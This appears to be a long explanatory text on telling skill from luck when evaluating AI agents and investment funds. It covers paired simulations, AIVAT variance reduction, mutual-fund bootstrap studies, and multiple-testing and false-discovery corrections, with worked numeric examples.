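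Nobody can replay those weeks with the same traders in the market. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* describes another season, which Nof1 held from 20 November to 3 December 2025, in which eight models traded American shares. Aigazine reports that a new model, Grok 4.20, won with a gain of 12 percent, and that Qwen3 Max's account stood at $5,953 after the season. This fits the view that Qwen3 Max's earlier win was luck but doesn't prove it, since a model could be good at trading cryptocurrencies and bad at trading shares.

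An organiser could learn more from a single season by giving each model several accounts. The gaps between accounts of the same model would show how much luck matters, as repeated runs did in Wang's replays of the stock market. But the accounts would all face the same market, so if a model tends to bet on rising prices and prices happen to rise, all its accounts would do well together.

### Giving every agent the same conditions

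In a simulation, the evaluator controls the environment and can make two agents face the same luck. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. With a shared seed, both agents meet the same customers and the same late deliveries. The evaluator then looks at the difference between the agents in each simulated year. Here is an invented example, with profits in dollars:

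| Seed | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 900 | 300 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 2,500 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| 4 | 2,100 | 1,700 | 400 |
| 5 | 3,400 | 3,100 | 300 |

Agent A earns $300 more on average. The differences within the five pairs vary far less than the profits, so their average has a standard error of only $55 and a t-statistic of 5.5 (p = 0.005). Five pairs are therefore enough to conclude that A is better in this simulation. A comparison that ignores the pairing gives the same $300 difference a standard error of $748 and a t-statistic of 0.4, which makes it look like noise.

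Pairing also works when the shared condition is a task. In January, METR compared two versions of its testing software, Vivaria and Inspect, on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes with Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with Inspect (39 to 150). The intervals overlap almost completely, but they describe how each horizon might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and both versions used the same ones. When METR compared the scores task by task, both o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria. For the same reason, overlapping intervals in METR's list of horizons don't show that two models are equally able.

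Real pairs rarely match as closely as the invented ones, because a shared seed fixes the environment's randomness but not the language model's. If the environment causes half of the variance in profits and affects both agents alike, pairing halves the number of runs needed, but if it causes a tenth, pairing cuts that number by only a tenth.

The environments can also drift apart. Suppose the simulator uses the next number in its sequence for each random event. If agent A places one extra order on day 3, and each order uses up a number for its delivery time, A's customers on day 4 will differ from B's. The programmer can prevent this by giving each kind of event on each day its own seed. Even then, the agents' decisions gradually put them in different situations, so a cola shortage in July hurts only the agent that sells cola.

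### Subtracting the luck of the cards

This problem is extreme in poker. In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em (a two-player game with no cap on bets) against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. Professionals consider that margin huge, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

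The AIVAT method is based on control variates. A control variate is a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the score and whose true average the evaluator knows. The evaluator corrects the score by subtracting the quantity's deviation from its average, which removes luck without changing the expected score.

A simplified hand shows how this works. The agent has an equal chance of a good or a bad card. With a good card it wins 100 or 20 chips, and with a bad one it loses 80 or breaks even, each equally often. It wins 10 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 64. A good card is worth 60 chips on average and a bad one −40, so before the deal the hand is worth 10. The correction for a card is

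value before the deal − value after the deal,

or 10 − 60 = −50 for a good card and 10 + 40 = +50 for a bad one. The four possible results become 50, −30, −30 and 50. Their average is still 10, but the standard deviation is 40. Since the number of hands needed is proportional to the variance, it falls by 61 percent.

The evaluator doesn't need to know the cards' true values. If u(a) is any estimate of the hand's value after card a, the correction for the dealt card, o, is E[u(a)] − u(o). Averaged over all cards with their true probabilities, this is E[u] − E[u] = 0. With poor estimates of 30 and −10 in the example, the corrections are −20 and +20, and the corrected results still average 10, with a standard deviation of 50. Very bad estimates could increase the variance, but they can't favour either player if the evaluator sets them in advance.

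Earlier methods corrected for luck in the cards, and AIVAT also corrects for the agent's own random choices. Good poker players have to be unpredictable, so a program may bet 30 percent of the time and check the other 70. The evaluator knows these probabilities and can treat the choice like another card. AIVAT also uses the fact that opponents can't see the agent's private cards, so they would have acted the same way whatever those cards were. It can therefore score one observed hand as an average over all the cards the agent could have held, weighted by how likely each was given the agent's bets.

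Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT can reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of 10. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a small poker program played a million games against itself, and AIVAT lowered the standard deviation by 68 percent. That cuts the variance, and therefore the number of hands needed, to about a tenth. With the same reduction, Claudico's 80,000 hands would have been as informative as 800,000, and a t-statistic of 2 would have become about 6. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), researchers have since used AIVAT to evaluate the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus.

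No one seems to have published a use of AIVAT in business simulations with language models, so this example is hypothetical. The simulator's author knows the probabilities of good and bad weather and can correct each year's profit for the weather that occurred. If the weather's estimated effect has a correlation of 0.8 with profit, the best correction leaves 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, of the variance, so five corrected runs are about as precise as 14 uncorrected ones. Unlike pairing, the correction also works when the other agent was tested last year with different seeds. Combining the correction with pairing gains little, because both remove the same luck.

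Correcting for the agent's own choices would be harder. The evaluator would need the probability and estimated value of each choice the agent could have made, but a language model gives probabilities for tokens, and a decision such as ordering 40 cans may take hundreds of tokens of reasoning. In live markets, evaluators can't even correct for chance events, because nobody knows the true probabilities of price movements.

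### Partial credit

Under pass/fail scoring, a run that fails at the last of ten stages counts the same as one that fails at the first. Partial credit records the difference, which is why evaluators also use milestones for dangerous tasks that no agent has yet completed. For business simulations, *AutoVend* lists several ways to supplement the final balance, including progress rates and methods that trace gains and losses to particular actions.

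Partial credit helps most in explaining why an agent failed. It says less about how often the agent will succeed. Suppose five runs attempt a task with four stages. All five complete the first stage, four the second, three the third and one the last. Multiplying the rates for the separate stages gives

5/5 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/5,

exactly the result of counting completed runs. To learn more about the success rate, the evaluator needs extra data. One option is to save the state of the three runs that reached the last stage and restart each of them ten times from there. This gives 30 attempts at the last stage for much less than the price of 30 full runs, although they share only three starting points and add nothing about the earlier stages.

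Ranking agents by partial credit is riskier. An agent that completes nine of ten stages in every run but never the last scores 90 percent, although it never finishes the task. It would rank above an agent that finishes half of its runs and fails at the first stage in the rest, which scores 50 percent. Before using partial credit in place of completion, an evaluator should check that agents with more partial credit also finish more often on shorter tasks of the same kind, where full runs are practical. Even then, the result may not hold for tasks long enough for the agent to derail.

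## Simulating a world without skill

When an evaluator tests many agents, some will score well by luck. The evaluator should therefore compare the best scores with the best scores that luck alone would produce. Nobody can observe a world in which no agent has any skill, so the evaluator has to simulate one. Financial economists simulate such worlds using the records of real funds. Two teams did so with similar data and reached opposite conclusions about fund managers, and the reasons they disagreed matter for testing agents too.

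### Taking the skill out of real returns

Fama and French used the monthly returns of 3,156 American stock funds over the 273 months from January 1984 to September 2006. They built the luck distribution in six steps:

1. Estimate each fund's alpha with a factor regression.
2. Subtract that alpha from each of the fund's monthly returns. If the alpha is 0.3 percent a month, a gain of 2.1 percent becomes a gain of 1.8 percent. The fund keeps its ups and downs, but its alpha over the whole period is now exactly zero.
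3. Draw 273 months at random from the 273 calendar months, with replacement. Every fund gets the same months.
4. Run the regressions again on the drawn months. Any alpha that a fund now shows is luck.
5. Sort the funds by the t-statistics of their alphas and record the percentiles. The 95th percentile, for example, is the value that 5 percent of the funds exceed.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are 10,000 simulated worlds, and compare their percentiles with the real ones.

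The ranking uses t-statistics instead of alpha because funds with short records or risky strategies can easily show a huge alpha by luck, and they would fill the top of a ranking by alpha. T-statistics put risky and cautious funds on the same scale.

### Two simulations and two answers

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues used the method before Fama and French did. In *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?* (2006), they concluded that a sizable minority of managers pick stocks well enough to more than cover their costs. The 2005 working version covers 1,788 funds with at least 60 months of returns between 1975 and 2002. The researchers chose simulation over a textbook formula because the alphas of 48 percent of the funds did not follow a normal distribution.

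For each fund, the researchers kept the residuals, the unexplained part of each month's return. They drew residuals at random and added them to the returns implied by the fund's betas, leaving out its alpha. Across 1,000 such simulations, an average of nine funds had an alpha above 10 percent a year by luck, compared with 29 funds in reality.

Fama and French found much less skill. These are their t-statistics with three factors (market, size and value):

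| Percentile of funds | Simulated world | Real funds, after fees | Real funds, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

An alpha of zero after fees means that a manager has just enough skill to cover the fund's costs. The real 95th percentile was 1.54, compared with an average of 1.68 in the simulations, so even the successful funds did slightly worse than they would have if every manager had just enough skill to cover those costs. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3 percent a year while they were in the sample. About 90 percent of the simulated worlds had a better 90th percentile, though many investors would call such a record skill.

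Some managers may still be able to cover the fees. If a few good funds are mixed with many bad ones, the bad ones pull every percentile down, including the highest. Because the 99th percentile was about the same as in the simulations, Fama and French infer that some managers do earn back their costs. An investor can't tell those managers from bad ones who were lucky.

Before fees, the 95th percentile was 2.04, higher than in 92 percent of the simulations. The 5th percentile was −2.19, and only 4 percent of the simulations had a lower one. Both extremes are further out than luck would usually put them, which suggests that some managers add value and others destroy it. The evidence for good managers is moderate, since the 95th percentile was at least as high in 8 percent of the simulations without skill. Fama and French looked at many percentiles at once, and they call their inferences "somewhat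 informal". An evaluator can avoid this weakness by choosing one percentile before seeing the data.

The simulation can't correct for a bad benchmark. When Fama and French used the market as the only factor, returns after fees seemed to show strong evidence of skill. Most of that evidence disappeared once they added size and value as factors.

### How widely skill varies

To learn how much skill there was, Fama and French put some back. They gave each fund a random true alpha before fees, drawn from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ percent a year, and repeated the simulation for different values of σ. They looked for the σ that reproduced the real percentiles. For the 95th percentile, where the real value was 2.04, the results were:

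| Spread of true alpha, σ | Simulated 95th percentile | Simulations below the real value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 92% |
| 0.75% a year | 1.83 | 82% |
| 1.25% a year | 2.02 | 56% |
| 1.75% a year | 2.26 | 18% |

A σ of 1.25 fits best, because about half of the simulations then fall on each side of the real value. A slightly smaller σ fits the 99th percentile better, and a slightly larger one fits the worst funds better. Fama and French put σ between 0.75 and 1.75, accepting a 20 percent chance of error at each end. Among funds with more than $1 billion, the results of the more successful funds suggest a σ of only about 0.75 to 1.

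With a σ of 1.25, about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25 percent a year before fees. The standard error of a typical fund's alpha is 3.4 percent a year, so skill accounts for only about 12 percent of the variance in measured alphas, and luck for the rest. The simulation can estimate such a small spread because it has thousands of funds, but it can't estimate any single fund's skill that precisely.

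### Why every fund needs the same months

Funds own many of the same shares, so they tend to be lucky or unlucky together, even after the regression has removed the effects of the factors. Kosowski and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.09 between the residuals of two funds, which they considered very low. But even a low correlation matters when there are many funds. If 1,000 funds were independent, the standard deviation of their average t-statistic across simulated worlds would be 1/√1000, or about 0.03. With a correlation of 0.09 between every pair, it would be about √0.09, or 0.3.

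In some worlds without skill, luck therefore raises all the percentiles by 0.3 or more. A simulation that draws each fund's months separately almost never produces such a world, because good and bad luck cancel out across funds. If the real funds had a lucky period together, comparing them with this simulation makes their luck look like skill.

Kosowski and colleagues reported that the real 95th percentile was higher than the simulated one in more than 99 percent of their simulations. When Fama and French repeated the exercise for the same period, 1975 to 2002, but drew the same months for all funds, the figure fell to 82 percent. It fell to 68 percent when they also included funds with as few as 8 months of returns, because a 60-month minimum favours funds that did well enough to survive. The period mattered too, since the corresponding figure for 1984 to 2006 is only 24 percent.

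Kosowski and colleagues had tried a joint version, and it hardly changed their results. But they drew only the residuals jointly, not the factor returns, so they missed that both tend to become more volatile in the same months.

The two methods also give different results for British funds. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2017) found that Fama and French's method gives wider confidence intervals than Kosowski's because it preserves the correlation between funds. According to the abstract reprinted by Evidence Investor, 5 percent of British managers beat the luck distribution before fees under Kosowski's method, and none did under Fama and French's.

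### Testing both methods on known skill

Harvey and Liu settled much of the dispute by testing both methods on artificial histories in which they knew which funds had skill. They took 186 funds with complete records from 1984 to 1988 and set their alphas to zero. In some histories, they gave a chosen share of the funds skill. They created each five-year history by drawing months at random, then deleted returns until the records were as long as those of real funds. They applied each method to 100,000 of these histories.

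When no fund had any skill, a test at the 5 percent level should give a false alarm in 5 percent of the histories. Kosowski's method gave false alarms in 8.5 percent of them when used to test the best fund and in 23.2 percent when used to test the 90th percentile. Drawing only the residuals jointly still produced false alarms in 7 to 10 percent of the histories.

Fama and French's method had the opposite problem and usually missed skill that was there. Harvey and Liu gave 5 percent of the funds an information ratio of 0.75, which meant an average alpha of about 4.5 percent a year. At the 10 percent significance level, the method detected skill among the funds in at most 15.0 percent of the histories. A test that ignored the data and reported skill at random one time in ten would have done so in 10 percent.

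Fama and French had written that their simulations have power. Both statements can be true because the two studies addressed different questions. Fama and French were estimating how widely skill varies, in both directions, across 3,156 funds, while Harvey and Liu were testing whether the method detects a handful of skilled funds among many with no skill.

Short records cause much of the missing power. When Fama and French draw the same calendar months for every fund, a fund that existed for only 23 months has no return in most of the drawn months. It may have 35 returns in one simulation and 11 in another. A regression with four factors and an alpha estimates five coefficients, so 11 returns leave 6 degrees of freedom and 23 leave 18. With normal residuals, luck produces a t-statistic above 5 about 26 times as often with 6 degrees of freedom as with 18. Simulations in which the fund has extra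 returns don't make up for this, because the t-distribution changes little beyond about 20 returns. The simulations therefore produce extreme t-statistics more often than luck really does, and good funds no longer stand out.

The simplest remedy is to leave out funds with fewer than 60 months of returns. In the same test, this raised the power of a comparison based on the best fund from 5.6 to 22.4 percent, with a false alarm rate of 8.5 percent at the 10 percent level. But it would exclude more than a quarter of all funds. Harvey and Liu's other remedy keeps every fund with at least 12 months of returns. It resamples each fund separately to estimate its plausible range of t-statistics, then drops the fund from any simulated world in which its t-statistic falls far outside that range. This removes about 15 of 2,876 funds per simulation, and the false alarm rate stays close to 10 percent.

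Even the repaired test often fails to detect skill. When a tenth of the funds had an information ratio of 1, the highest power was 66.3 percent, using the 99th percentile. Using the 90th percentile gave only 37.5 percent. Skilled funds are hard to find because there are so many unskilled ones. In the baseline test with complete records, the best skilled funds had an average alpha of 11.1 percent a year, while the luckiest unskilled funds had 13.6 percent.

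Harvey and Liu recommend drawing the same months for all funds, requiring longer records and using a high percentile. With these changes, the real data show more skill than Fama and French found and less than Kosowski and colleagues did.

### The same simulation for agents

Nobody seems to have published a luck distribution of this kind for coding or customer-service agents, so the following version is an adaptation. The evaluator has a table with several runs of every agent on every task, and equally many runs of a no-skill comparison, such as a simple script. If scores are amounts, such as profits or running times, the evaluator can use subtraction:

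1. For each agent and task, average the runs and subtract the script's average on the same task. The mean of these differences over all tasks is the agent's estimated skill. Divide it by its standard error to get a t-statistic.
2. Subtract each agent's estimated skill from all its results.
3. Draw as many tasks as the table contains, with replacement, and use the same tasks for every agent.
4. For each drawn task, draw runs with replacement from each agent's recorded runs of it. Do the same for the script.
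5. Recompute all the t-statistics and record the highest one, or a percentile chosen in advance.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 10,000 times and compare the real value with the simulated ones.

Tasks take the place of months. A task that happens to suit one model suits all the agents built on that model, and drawing the same tasks for every agent preserves this shared advantage. If several agents ran side by side in the same sessions, the evaluator should draw whole sessions in step 4 to preserve any shocks the agents shared. If the tasks come in families of similar problems, step 3 should draw whole families, as METR's bootstrap does.

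Earlier work has used both kinds of draw. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) resamples tasks jointly for all the agents on a leaderboard, including the 173 on SWE-bench Verified. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) resamples complete sessions within each combination of agent and task. Both papers measure the uncertainty of real results, so neither removes the agents' skill before resampling.

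Xu and colleagues estimate how much luck inflates the leader's score, but they leave the skill in, which causes a problem. Suppose two agents are equally good, but one leads by 2 points because the tasks happened to suit it. An ordinary bootstrap treats the 2 points as a real advantage, so the lucky agent wins too many of the resamples. Xu and colleagues therefore draw 268 tasks instead of 500, which makes the noise larger relative to the accidental lead, and then scale the result back. The luck distribution avoids this problem because step 2 sets all agents level before resampling.

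Step 4 makes the test slightly too cautious. Each task's average already contains luck from its runs, so resampling the runs as well counts part of that luck twice. With 100 tasks, five runs of each and both variances at 0.10, as in the earlier illustrations, the standard error of a score should be 3.5 points, but this method gives about 3.7. For a claim about only the tasks in the benchmark, the evaluator should skip step 3 and resample only the runs. This understates the variance between runs. With two runs per task, resampling captures only half of that variance, so the evaluator has to double the resampled variance.

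Agents that attempted only a few tasks cause the same problem as funds with short records. If an agent has results for 10 of 200 tasks, about 3 percent of the draws leave it with four or fewer results, and its t-statistic can then be enormous. The evaluator should set a minimum number of tasks or drop implausible values, as Harvey and Liu do.

### Pass-or-fail results

Subtraction doesn't work when each run either passes or fails. Suppose an agent passes three tasks out of three, and the no-skill rate is 50 percent. An agent without skill would do this one time in eight. After the evaluator subtracts the estimated skill of 0.5, all three results are 0.5, so every resample averages 50 percent. Because the simulated scores never vary by luck, the real score looks impossible without skill. The error is smaller for less extreme scores but doesn't vanish. For 15 passes in 20, the simulated scores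 have a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points, but the scores of an agent that passes half the time have a standard deviation of 11.2.

One alternative is a fitted null. The evaluator runs the script many times to estimate its pass rate on each task, then simulates every agent's results at those rates. If the script passes a task 30 percent of the time, each simulated agent has a 30 percent chance of passing it. This method is simple, but it treats the agents' results as independent unless the evaluator also models how often variants of the same model pass and fail together.

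The other alternative is a permutation, which reuses the real results under different labels. If an agent is no better than the script, it doesn't matter which results are labeled as the agent's, so the computer swaps the two labels on each task with a probability of one half. Wang's random stock choices within a sector also rearrange what the agent did instead of subtracting an alpha.

In this invented example, an agent and a script each attempt six tasks five times:

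| Task | Agent's passes | Script's passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 17 | 9 | +8 |

Swapping the labels on a task reverses the sign of its difference. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose the signs. The total is +8 or more in 4 of them, when all six differences are positive or only one of the three smallest is negative. The p-value is 4/64, or 6.3 percent. Although the agent passed nearly twice as often as the script, six tasks are too few to show that it would do better on similar tasks.

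If the claim covers only these six tasks, the evaluator can shuffle the ten results within each task instead of swapping them as a block. A total of at least +8 then occurs in 3.0 percent of the shuffles. The evidence is stronger because this claim doesn't depend on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain.

With many agents, the computer should make the same swaps for all of them. If it swaps the labels on task 3 for one agent, it swaps them there for every agent, so agents that do well on the same tasks still do. The computer records the highest t-statistic in each simulated world, and the evaluator compares the real leader's t-statistic with these. For a single agent, the test is exact if the agent and the script are equally good on every task. For the best of many agents, the test is approximate and becomes more accurate with more tasks.

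### Checking the test with injected skill

Before trusting such a test, an evaluator can try it on agents with known skill, as Harvey and Liu did with funds. The evaluator simulates many tables of results in which no agent has skill and applies the test to each. The share of tables in which the test detects skill is its false positive rate. The evaluator then makes a few agents better and applies the test again, and the share is now the test's power. With pass-or-fail results, the evaluator can add skill by turning each failure into a pass with some probability. A probability of 40 percent raises a pass rate of 50 percent to 70 percent on average.

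Xu and colleagues checked their correction in a similar way, by simulating a leaderboard like SWE-bench Verified in which they knew every agent's true average. On average, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points too high after it.

Suppose 30 agents attempt 20 tasks once each, and the no-skill pass rate is 50 percent on every task. The evaluator plans to conclude that some agent has skill if the best one passes at least 17. If the agents are independent and have no skill, this rule gives a false alarm in 3.8 percent of the tables. Lowering the threshold to 16 raises that rate to 16 percent.

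If three of the 30 agents have a true pass rate of 70 percent, at least one agent reaches 17 passes in only 31 percent of the tables, so the test usually misses them. If their true rate is 80 percent, the power is 80 percent. With five independent runs of each task, the evaluator can set the threshold at 66 passes out of 100. The error rate is then 2.6 percent, and the power to detect three agents with a 70 percent pass rate rises from 31 percent to above 99 percent.

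The check also shows what happens when agents are related. Suppose the 30 agents are really six models with five scaffolds each. In the extreme case, all five variants of a model pass and fail exactly the same tasks. These are the chances of two impressive results when no agent has any skill:

| Result | 30 independent agents | Six models, five identical variants of each |
|---|---|---|
| The best agent passes at least 17 tasks | 3.8% | 0.8% |
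| At least three agents pass at least 15 tasks | 2.4% | 11.8% |

An evaluator who wrongly assumes the agents are independent is too slow to credit a single top agent with skill, because there are only six chances to be lucky. The evaluator is also far too quick to credit a group of good agents, since one lucky model produces five of them. Harvey and Liu's results for Kosowski's method follow a similar pattern, with false alarms much more common at the 90th percentile than for the best fund. Real variants of a model are neither independent nor identical, so the evaluator should create the artificial tables by drawing or swapping whole tasks from the real one, which preserves how closely the agents are related.

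## Counting false discoveries among many agents

Comparing a group's results with the luck distribution can show that some agents have skill, but an evaluator usually also wants to know which ones. If 200 agents without skill each take a test at the 5 percent level, about 10 will pass. The evaluator can try to avoid all such mistakes, or accept some as long as they make up a small share of the agents declared skilled.

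### Corrections for a list of ten p-values

Suppose an evaluator compares each of ten agents with a no-skill script and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The last three columns show the limit that each correction sets for the p-value at a given rank.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
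| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| Agents declared skilled | 7 without correction | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Seven agents have uncorrected p-values below 0.05. But if ten independent agents all lacked skill, the chance that at least one would get such a p-value would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections keep this chance, the family-wise error rate, at or below 5 percent.

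Bonferroni divides the 5 percent by the number of agents. With ten agents, each has a limit of 0.5 percent, which keeps the chance of any false discovery to at most 5 percent, however the agents' results are related. Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and divides the 5 percent by the number of agents left, first 10, then 9, then 8, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit, here the fourth.

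Holm's p-value limits are looser than Bonferroni's, but the method still keeps the chance of any false discovery to at most 5 percent. Suppose k agents have no skill. When the method first picks one of them by mistake, all k are still on the list, so the limit is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k has a p-value that small is at most 5 percent. Holm never finds fewer agents than Bonferroni, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is its simplicity.

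The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets the limit at rank i to i × 0.05/10. The evaluator finds the last p-value within its limit, then accepts that agent and every agent ranked before it. Here the last one is the sixth, at 0.028, so six agents count as skilled. They include the fourth, although its p-value of 0.021 is above its own limit of 0.020. The reasoning is that if all ten agents lacked skill, an average of 10 × 0.028, or 0.28, of them would have a p-value of 0.028 or less. Six agents do, and 0.28 is 4.7 percent of six, which is below the 5 percent target.

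The right choice depends on what the evaluator does next. A company that wants to announce that a particular agent has skill should use Holm, because a single false discovery would make the announcement wrong. An evaluator choosing agents for a longer second test can use Benjamini-Hochberg, since a lucky agent will probably fail the second test.

The difference grows with the number of agents. With 200 agents, Bonferroni's limit is 0.00025, which requires a t-statistic of about 3.66. An agent whose true skill is three standard errors above zero would pass an uncorrected test 85 percent of the time but the Bonferroni test only 25 percent of the time.

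All these methods depend on correct p-values. Armstrong (2022), in *False Discovery Rate Adjustments for Average Significance Level Controlling Tests*, notes that researchers typically apply Benjamini-Hochberg to tests that each keep their false positive rate at the stated level. If an evaluator treats ten runs of one task as ten independent tasks, the p-values will be too small, and none of these corrections will fix this.

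### Insignificant doesn't mean unskilled

Four agents in the table pass Benjamini-Hochberg but fail Bonferroni, which requires stronger evidence. Failing the stricter test doesn't show that an agent lacks skill.

Financial economists have disagreed about this distinction. In 2016, Harvey, Liu and Zhu examined 296 factors reported as significant in earlier papers. According to *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022), 158 of them failed the Bonferroni correction and 142 failed Holm's, and they concluded that many were likely false discoveries. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) objects that this conclusion treats "insignificant" as "false". It uses Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own estimates to calculate that only about 9 percent of factors with a t-statistic beyond 2 are false.

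The objection's logic is right, but the 9 percent figure is less certain. *The False Discovery Rate in Finance* (López de Prado and Fabozzi, 2026) proves that nobody can work out the false discovery rate from reported results alone if researchers searched through many strategies and published only a selection. An evaluator who has the results of every agent tested is better placed to estimate it.

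Some published findings fail even without a correction for multiple tests. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) cites a study that repeated the tests of 452 published stock market anomalies. In the new tests, 65 percent had t-statistics below the uncorrected threshold of 1.96, and 82 percent were below the stricter threshold of 2.78, which corrects for multiple tests. The 17 percent between the two thresholds are unproven, but some may be real.

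### Estimating the share without skill

Benjamini-Hochberg calculates the expected number of lucky agents as if every agent tested lacked skill. If many agents have skill, that number is too high. Barras and colleagues therefore use the p-values to estimate the share of mutual funds without skill.

A fund with a true alpha of zero is equally likely to have any p-value between 0 and 1, so 40 percent of such funds have p-values above 0.6. Funds with large positive or negative alphas mostly have p-values near 0. If almost all the high p-values come from zero-alpha funds, the evaluator can count them and extrapolate. When W out of M funds have p-values above a chosen value λ, the estimated share of zero-alpha funds is

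π₀ = W / [M · (1 − λ)].

The second step is to subtract the lucky funds. At a two-sided significance level γ, a zero-alpha fund has a chance of γ/2 of showing a significantly positive alpha and the same chance of showing a significantly negative one. If S is the share of all funds with significantly positive alphas, the estimated share with real skill is

S − π₀ · γ/2.

In an example by Barras and colleagues, 30 percent of funds have p-values above 0.6, so π₀ is 0.30/0.40, or 75 percent. At the 10 percent level, 5.6 percent of funds have significantly positive alphas. Luck accounts for 0.75 × 5, or 3.75 percent, which leaves 1.85 percent with skill, so about two thirds of the funds with significantly positive alphas were lucky. The same subtraction in the lower tail gives the share of funds with truly negative alphas.

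Barras and colleagues applied the method to 2,076 American stock funds with at least 60 months of returns between 1975 and 2006. They estimated that 75.4 percent had zero alpha after costs, 24.0 percent had negative alpha and 0.6 percent had positive alpha. At the 20 percent significance level, 170 funds had significantly positive alphas, but luck should have produced about 157 of these among the zero-alpha funds alone. The difference of 13 is too small to distinguish from zero. Yet the estimated alphas of the funds with significantly positive results averaged 4.8 to 6.5 percent a year, depending on the significance level.

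Before fund expenses, the estimated share of funds with positive alphas was 9.6 percent, so most of the skilled managers' gains went to the fund companies instead of investors. The share after expenses fell from 14.4 percent in early 1990 to 0.6 percent in late 2006.

The estimates also helped predict which funds would do well. For each year from 1980 to 2006, Barras and colleagues formed a portfolio of funds with high t-statistics, using a stricter cutoff when they estimated that more of the top funds were lucky. The portfolio earned a significant alpha of 1.45 percent a year, more than portfolios that always held the top tenth of funds.

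### The same estimate for 200 agents

Suppose an evaluator compares 200 agents with a script, and 80 of them have two-sided p-values above 0.5. The estimated share without skill is 80/(200 × 0.5), or 80 percent, which is 160 agents. Of these, 5 percent, or 8, should reach the upper 5 percent tail by luck. If 20 agents are in that tail, about 8 of them (40 percent) are false discoveries and about 12 have real skill.

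The 8 is only an average. If the 160 unskilled agents are independent, between 3 and 13 of them will land in the upper tail in 96 percent of tests, so the false share could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 65 percent. The method also doesn't identify which agents were lucky, but the evaluator can get a group with a smaller false share by using a stricter cutoff. If 10 agents are in the upper 1 percent tail, where 1.6 would be expected by luck, the false share is only about 16 percent.

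The p-values used to estimate π₀ have to be two-sided. In a one-sided test, an agent that does much worse than the script has a p-value near 1. With λ at 0.5, the formula would count that agent as two agents without skill, even though it is less likely to get a high score by luck than a single agent without skill.

Pass-or-fail results require an adjustment too. Suppose each agent attempts 20 tasks and an agent without skill succeeds at each one 50 percent of the time. Any result from 8 to 12 successes has an exact two-sided p-value above 0.5, and an unskilled agent gets such a result 74 percent of the time rather than the 50 percent the formula assumes. If all the agents lacked skill, the formula would put the share without skill at about 147 percent. Dividing by 0.74 instead of 1 − λ corrects this. The evaluator should also use the exact tail probability to calculate the expected number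 of lucky agents. For 15 or more successes, that probability is 2.1 percent.

### When noisy data hide skill

The method works only if funds with real alphas have small p-values. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) shows that many of these funds don't, because fund returns are noisy.

The returns of an average fund have a standard deviation of about 5 percent a month, and the factors explain about 80 percent of the variance. The average fund in the data has 180 months of returns. The standard error of its alpha is therefore

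√(0.05² × 0.2 / 180) = 0.00167,

or 0.167 percent a month, which is 2 percent a year. A fund with a true alpha of 2 percent is only one standard error from zero, and it has a p-value above 0.5 about a third of the time. Since the formula divides by 0.5, it doubles this figure and counts about 65 percent of such funds as having zero alpha. For funds with an alpha of 1 percent, it does so 90 percent of the time. The errors are the same for negative alphas.

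Adding more funds doesn't make the estimates more accurate. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou compare adding funds to weighing more people on a biased scale. Longer records help, but in their simulations with alphas of 1 percent, even two hundred years of returns didn't produce accurate estimates.

In one of their simulations, only 6 percent of funds had zero alpha, 86 percent had an alpha of −1 percent a year and 8 percent had an alpha of +1 percent. The method estimated that 80 percent had zero alpha, 20 percent had negative alphas and almost none had positive ones. It gave similar estimates for real funds, so those estimates don't establish that most real funds have zero alpha.

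A simpler check supports the same conclusion. If 75 percent of funds earn just enough to cover their expenses, at least 75 percent should have positive alphas before expenses, but the method's estimate was only about 10 percent.

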